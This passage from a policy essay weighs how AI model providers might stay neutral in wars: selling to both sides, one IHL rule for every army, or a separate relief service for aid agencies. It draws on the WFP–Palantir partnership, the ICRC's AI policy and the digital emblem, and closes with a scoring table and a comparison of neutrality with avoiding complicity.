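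Sanctions law prevents most American and European companies from selling equally to both sides in many current wars. The United States sanctions Iran and Hamas, and the European Union bars the sale of many technologies to Russia. An American company could still sell to both sides in a war between two countries that its government does not sanction, such as India and Pakistan, if it obtained any export licences it needed.

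A provider that served both armies would find it hard to keep a promise of secrecy. Anthropic has committed to reporting significant misuse to the American government, so an army that the government distrusted would have little reason to believe its requests were private. If both armies used the model to find targets faster, the war might also kill more people.

### Hold every army to one rule

A provider could instead serve armies under the same rule for every country, most obviously compliance with international humanitarian law (IHL). It would write the rule into every military contract, along with a right to investigate possible breaches and stop service. It would look equally hard for breaches by every army and publish what it did about them.

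Microsoft's decision on Unit 8200 and Shany's proposal to write IHL into Claude's constitution both follow this approach. So does a pledge that the Cybersecurity Tech Accord endorsed in late 2024. According to D'Cunha and Vignati of the ICRC, the pledge commits signatories to ensuring that their products are "developed, designed, distributed, and used in compliance" with IHL. This is demanding because a company that took "used" literally would have to police its customers.

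A provider cannot enforce limits on uses it cannot see, and Anthropic could not see what officers asked Claude on classified networks. The original contract must also give the provider the right to stop supplying its model. Hickey and colleagues note that some American government contracts require suppliers to keep performing "mission-essential functions" even in a crisis. A company that found a breach would have to judge an army's conduct from partial evidence, and if the army were its own country's, the company would risk the treatment Anthropic received.

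### Keep a separate service for relief work

In the least ambitious design, the provider keeps selling to whomever it likes but runs another copy of its model for hospitals and relief agencies, with separate staff and on machines that no army uses. It admits agencies by published criteria, wherever they work, and promises not to train on their data or share it with military customers. It also gives them a copy to run themselves if the provider ever withdraws.

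Physically separating relief agencies' systems from military ones is technically feasible, since cloud companies already keep separate buildings for the Pentagon. No big provider appears to offer relief agencies such complete separation.

Aid agencies already depend heavily on ordinary commercial models. In a January 2026 survey for the Humanitarian Leadership Academy's *How are humanitarians using artificial intelligence?* (2026), 95.3 per cent of the 1,729 respondents, who came from more than 120 countries, had used AI for work. Among those who used it to support their work, 67.8 per cent relied on commercial tools such as ChatGPT and Copilot. Respondents chose to take part, so the survey probably overstates use across the sector. Aid workers also relied on Claude, according to *Global study highlights shadow AI as humanitarian workers outpace organizations*, which describes the academy's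 survey from the year before.

Most of this work is writing, research, summarising and translation. LSE (2026), a consultancy paper from the London School of Economics, found that CARE International UK and the Austrian Red Cross also use such tools to check data and manage databases.

Individual workers often choose the supplier. Only 23.3 per cent of the academy's respondents said their organisation had a formal AI policy, and only 13 per cent did at local organisations, whose staff use AI most often. If a worker pastes a displaced family's story into a personal AI account, the agency has in effect acquired a supplier without knowing it. A separate relief service would not protect people whose case notes went to another service. It would also have to be available where aid workers use AI. In Sudan, 60 per cent of respondents used AI daily, but Anthropic does not list Sudan as a supported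 country.

### The World Food Programme and Palantir

The World Food Programme (WFP), the UN's food aid agency, is the best-documented case of a relief agency sharing a supplier with an army. In 2019 it announced a five-year partnership with Palantir, which makes the Maven Smart System. WFP said it would use Palantir's Foundry software to combine its data and deliver food and cash more cheaply.

Critics immediately objected to the deal. Responsible Data's *Open Letter to WFP re* (2019) warned that it could seriously damage the agency's reputation and its ability to do its job. Privacy International, one of the letter's 65 signatories, argued in *One of the UN's largest aid programmes just signed a deal* that working with Palantir conflicted with neutrality, regardless of one's view of American foreign policy.

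WFP's dependence on Palantir has since grown. *Drop Palantir* (Global Digital Justice Forum, 2026), an open letter, says a WFP system built on Palantir's Foundry is now used in most of the agency's logistics. It quotes a leaked internal audit from August 2025, which found that WFP had not adequately addressed "key privacy concerns" about the system. The letter also says WFP renewed the contract for five years in July 2026, but *UN moves to renew Palantir deal despite unresolved privacy, governance risks* (Kimery, 2026) reported on 10 August that the agency was still preparing to renew and had not settled how it would eventually leave Palantir.

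After seven years, there appears to be no public evidence that a government or armed group turned WFP away because of Palantir, or that people refused its food for that reason. The warnings of harm to trust may still be right, because commanders who block convoys seldom explain why.

Harm from exposed data is easier to document. Swissinfo's *The Red Cross plans to extend its protection to cyberspace* reports that hackers obtained sensitive data about 600,000 households in Gaza from the World Food Programme in May 2026. It does not connect the breach to Palantir. The security of the system mattered more to those families than which other customers its makers had.

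### The ICRC's policy on AI

The ICRC adopted an AI policy in 2024. *Trying to square the circle* (Devidal, 2024), written by one of the ICRC's senior policy advisers, explains the thinking behind it. The ICRC starts from a humanitarian problem and asks whether AI can help solve it safely. Staff should avoid AI if it would weaken the ICRC's ability to be physically present with people, and should not use it without effective safeguards.

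Devidal rejects the idea that technologies are "just tools". An agency's access and its staff's safety depend on how warring parties see it, and its choice of AI supplier can change that. Devidal wants purchasing rules to take this into account and warns against becoming locked in to one supplier, as seems to have happened to WFP. Under its technology strategy, the ICRC also measures every technology choice against neutrality, independence and impartiality, according to the International Red Cross and Red Crescent Movement (2025).

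That standard, if applied strictly, might exclude every large American provider. Haas gives a reason to be flexible, saying that agencies should compare an imperfect system with what people would have without it. Her example is Meditron, a medical language model the ICRC was considering, which could help health workers who otherwise have little access to expert knowledge.

### The digital emblem

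A provider that ran a separate relief service would want hostile hackers to recognise it. Since 2020 the ICRC has been developing a digital emblem that would mark computer systems the way a red cross on the roof marks a hospital.

*ADEM Core Specification* (Linker, 2026) sets out the design that the ICRC favours. The emblem is a short statement, normally cryptographically signed, that lists the internet addresses or domain names it protects and the dates when it is valid. A government or another trusted body adds a signed endorsement that confirms the signer's identity and right to claim protection.

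Suppose a hospital in South marks its patient-records server with an emblem, and South's health ministry endorses the emblem. Before attacking, a hacker in North's army looks up the emblem and checks that the signatures are genuine, that neither the emblem nor the endorsement has expired, and that the emblem covers the server. North may distrust South's ministry, so the hospital would be wise to get a second endorsement from a body North trusts.

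A hospital must not be able to detect when an attacker checks for its emblem. Fainchtein, Linker and colleagues (2026) explain in *Digital Emblems* that defenders could otherwise use the emblem as an alarm, and attackers would then stop looking for it. They also want hospitals to be able to remove the emblem without leaving a trace, since displaying it may sometimes attract an attack.

A working group on digital emblems began work in July 2025 at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), an open body that writes technical standards for the internet. The group's charter, IETF's *Digital Emblems*, calls for a list of requirements, then an overall design, and finally a method of finding and checking emblems through the internet's domain name system. The group planned to hold a final review of the requirements in November 2025 but was still drafting them in July 2026.

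On 9 July 2026 the ICRC presented a prototype of the digital emblem in Geneva. Hickey and colleagues call this a prototype deployment, but Swissinfo reports that testing and refinement will take several more years. States will also have to write the emblem into the Geneva Conventions' protocols. ETH Zurich built the prototype, and the first test with NATO was during a 2025 military exercise, according to Swiss Cyber Storm's *The Digital Emblem*.

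The emblem will cover the Red Cross and Red Crescent organisations and medical services, both military and civilian, but not WFP. Fainchtein and colleagues limit the emblem to services that "solely serve protected purposes", so a hospital could not mark a model that runs on servers it shares with other customers. A separate copy for hospitals might qualify, but it is unclear whether a commercial provider could get permission to mark it.

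The emblem is designed for cyber operations, so it would do little against a missile aimed at the building. Microsoft's *Making humanitarian protection visible in cyberspace* supports the project but acknowledges that the emblem creates no new legal protection. Another limit is that the emblem concerns what a system does, so a relief service could qualify even if its provider also supplied an army.

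### The four designs scored

The scores below assume an American provider that carries out each design honestly.

| Design | Abstention | Equal terms | Independence | Service by need |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse every army | Mostly passes. The provider supplies no army on purpose, but contractors and intruders still get through. | Partly passes. Both armies get the same refusal, but sanctions may cut off one side's civilians. | Partly passes. The provider has no military income to lose, but its government might still compel it to sell. | Fails. The ban brings help to nobody and may shut out military hospitals. |
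| Sell to both sides | Fails. The provider helps two armies to fight. | Passes where the law allows it. Both armies buy the same product at the same price. | Fails in many wars. The provider's government can forbid one of the sales. | Fails. Armies get the service because they pay for it. |
| One rule for every army | Fails. An army that obeys the rule can still use the model in combat. | Partly passes. The rule is the same for every customer, but sanctions may stop one army from becoming a customer. | Partly passes. Anthropic kept two limits against its government's wishes but lost the Pentagon's business. | Partly passes. The rule protects civilians on both sides but brings them no help. |
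| Separate relief service | Partly passes. The relief service stays out of the fighting, but the rest of the company may not. | Partly passes. Agencies on both sides get the same service, but the armies may not. | Partly passes. The government could close the service, though agencies with their own copy could carry on. | Passes. Relief agencies can direct the help to the most urgent cases. |

A provider could combine two of these designs by refusing every army and running a relief service. That would come closest to neutrality, but sanctions and government orders would still limit the provider, and it would have to give up all its military income.

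### Whether neutrality is worth having

The best argument for neutrality is Terry's point about access. If a provider had stayed out of every war, an agency that used its model would have less to explain at a roadblock. Customers abroad would also have less reason to fear losing the service when their government had a dispute with the United States.

Unlike an ambulance crew, most providers do not need a warring party's consent to reach people. Sanctions and the company's own country restrictions prevent a clinic in Isfahan from using Claude. A neutral company could restrict fewer countries, but it could not lift the sanctions.

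Supporters of taking sides reply, as Terry once did, that neutrality between an invader and its victim favours the stronger. Their best example is Ukraine. A company that treated Ukraine and Russia alike would have had to either refuse to move Ukraine's data to safety or offer Russia the same help.

Helping the victim of aggression and helping one's own democracy are different aims. American companies that helped Ukraine served both, but in the Iran war the United States and Israel began the bombing. A company that had promised to side with victims would have had to decide whether its own government was the aggressor. Amodei's promise to defend democracies avoids that question by leaving military decisions to the government. Americans have a safeguard because they can vote out a government that starts a bad war, but the people of Minab cannot.

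Some campaigners care more about avoiding complicity than about treating both sides equally. The Global Digital Justice Forum wants the World Food Programme to stop working with Palantir, largely because of the company's work for armies, intelligence agencies and immigration enforcement. Switching to a supplier that served both sides of a war would not answer that objection.

Refusing to supply an army can also hurt civilians, because the army may turn to a weaker model that gives worse legal advice, like the small ones Li and colleagues tested. This is a reason to be careful about withdrawing, but it is a weak general defence of suppliers, because a better model can also help an army carry out more strikes.

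Avoiding complicity seems a better guide than neutrality for a company's military business, because it concerns what the product does to people and can apply to allies and enemies alike. Neutrality is worth the sacrifices it requires mainly where people's safety depends on the trust of both sides, as it does for relief agencies. A provider that also supplies an army may struggle to earn that trust, however carefully it separates the two services. It could help more by giving agencies a model to run on their own machines, so that nobody at a roadblock would have to trust the provider to keep their data from an army.
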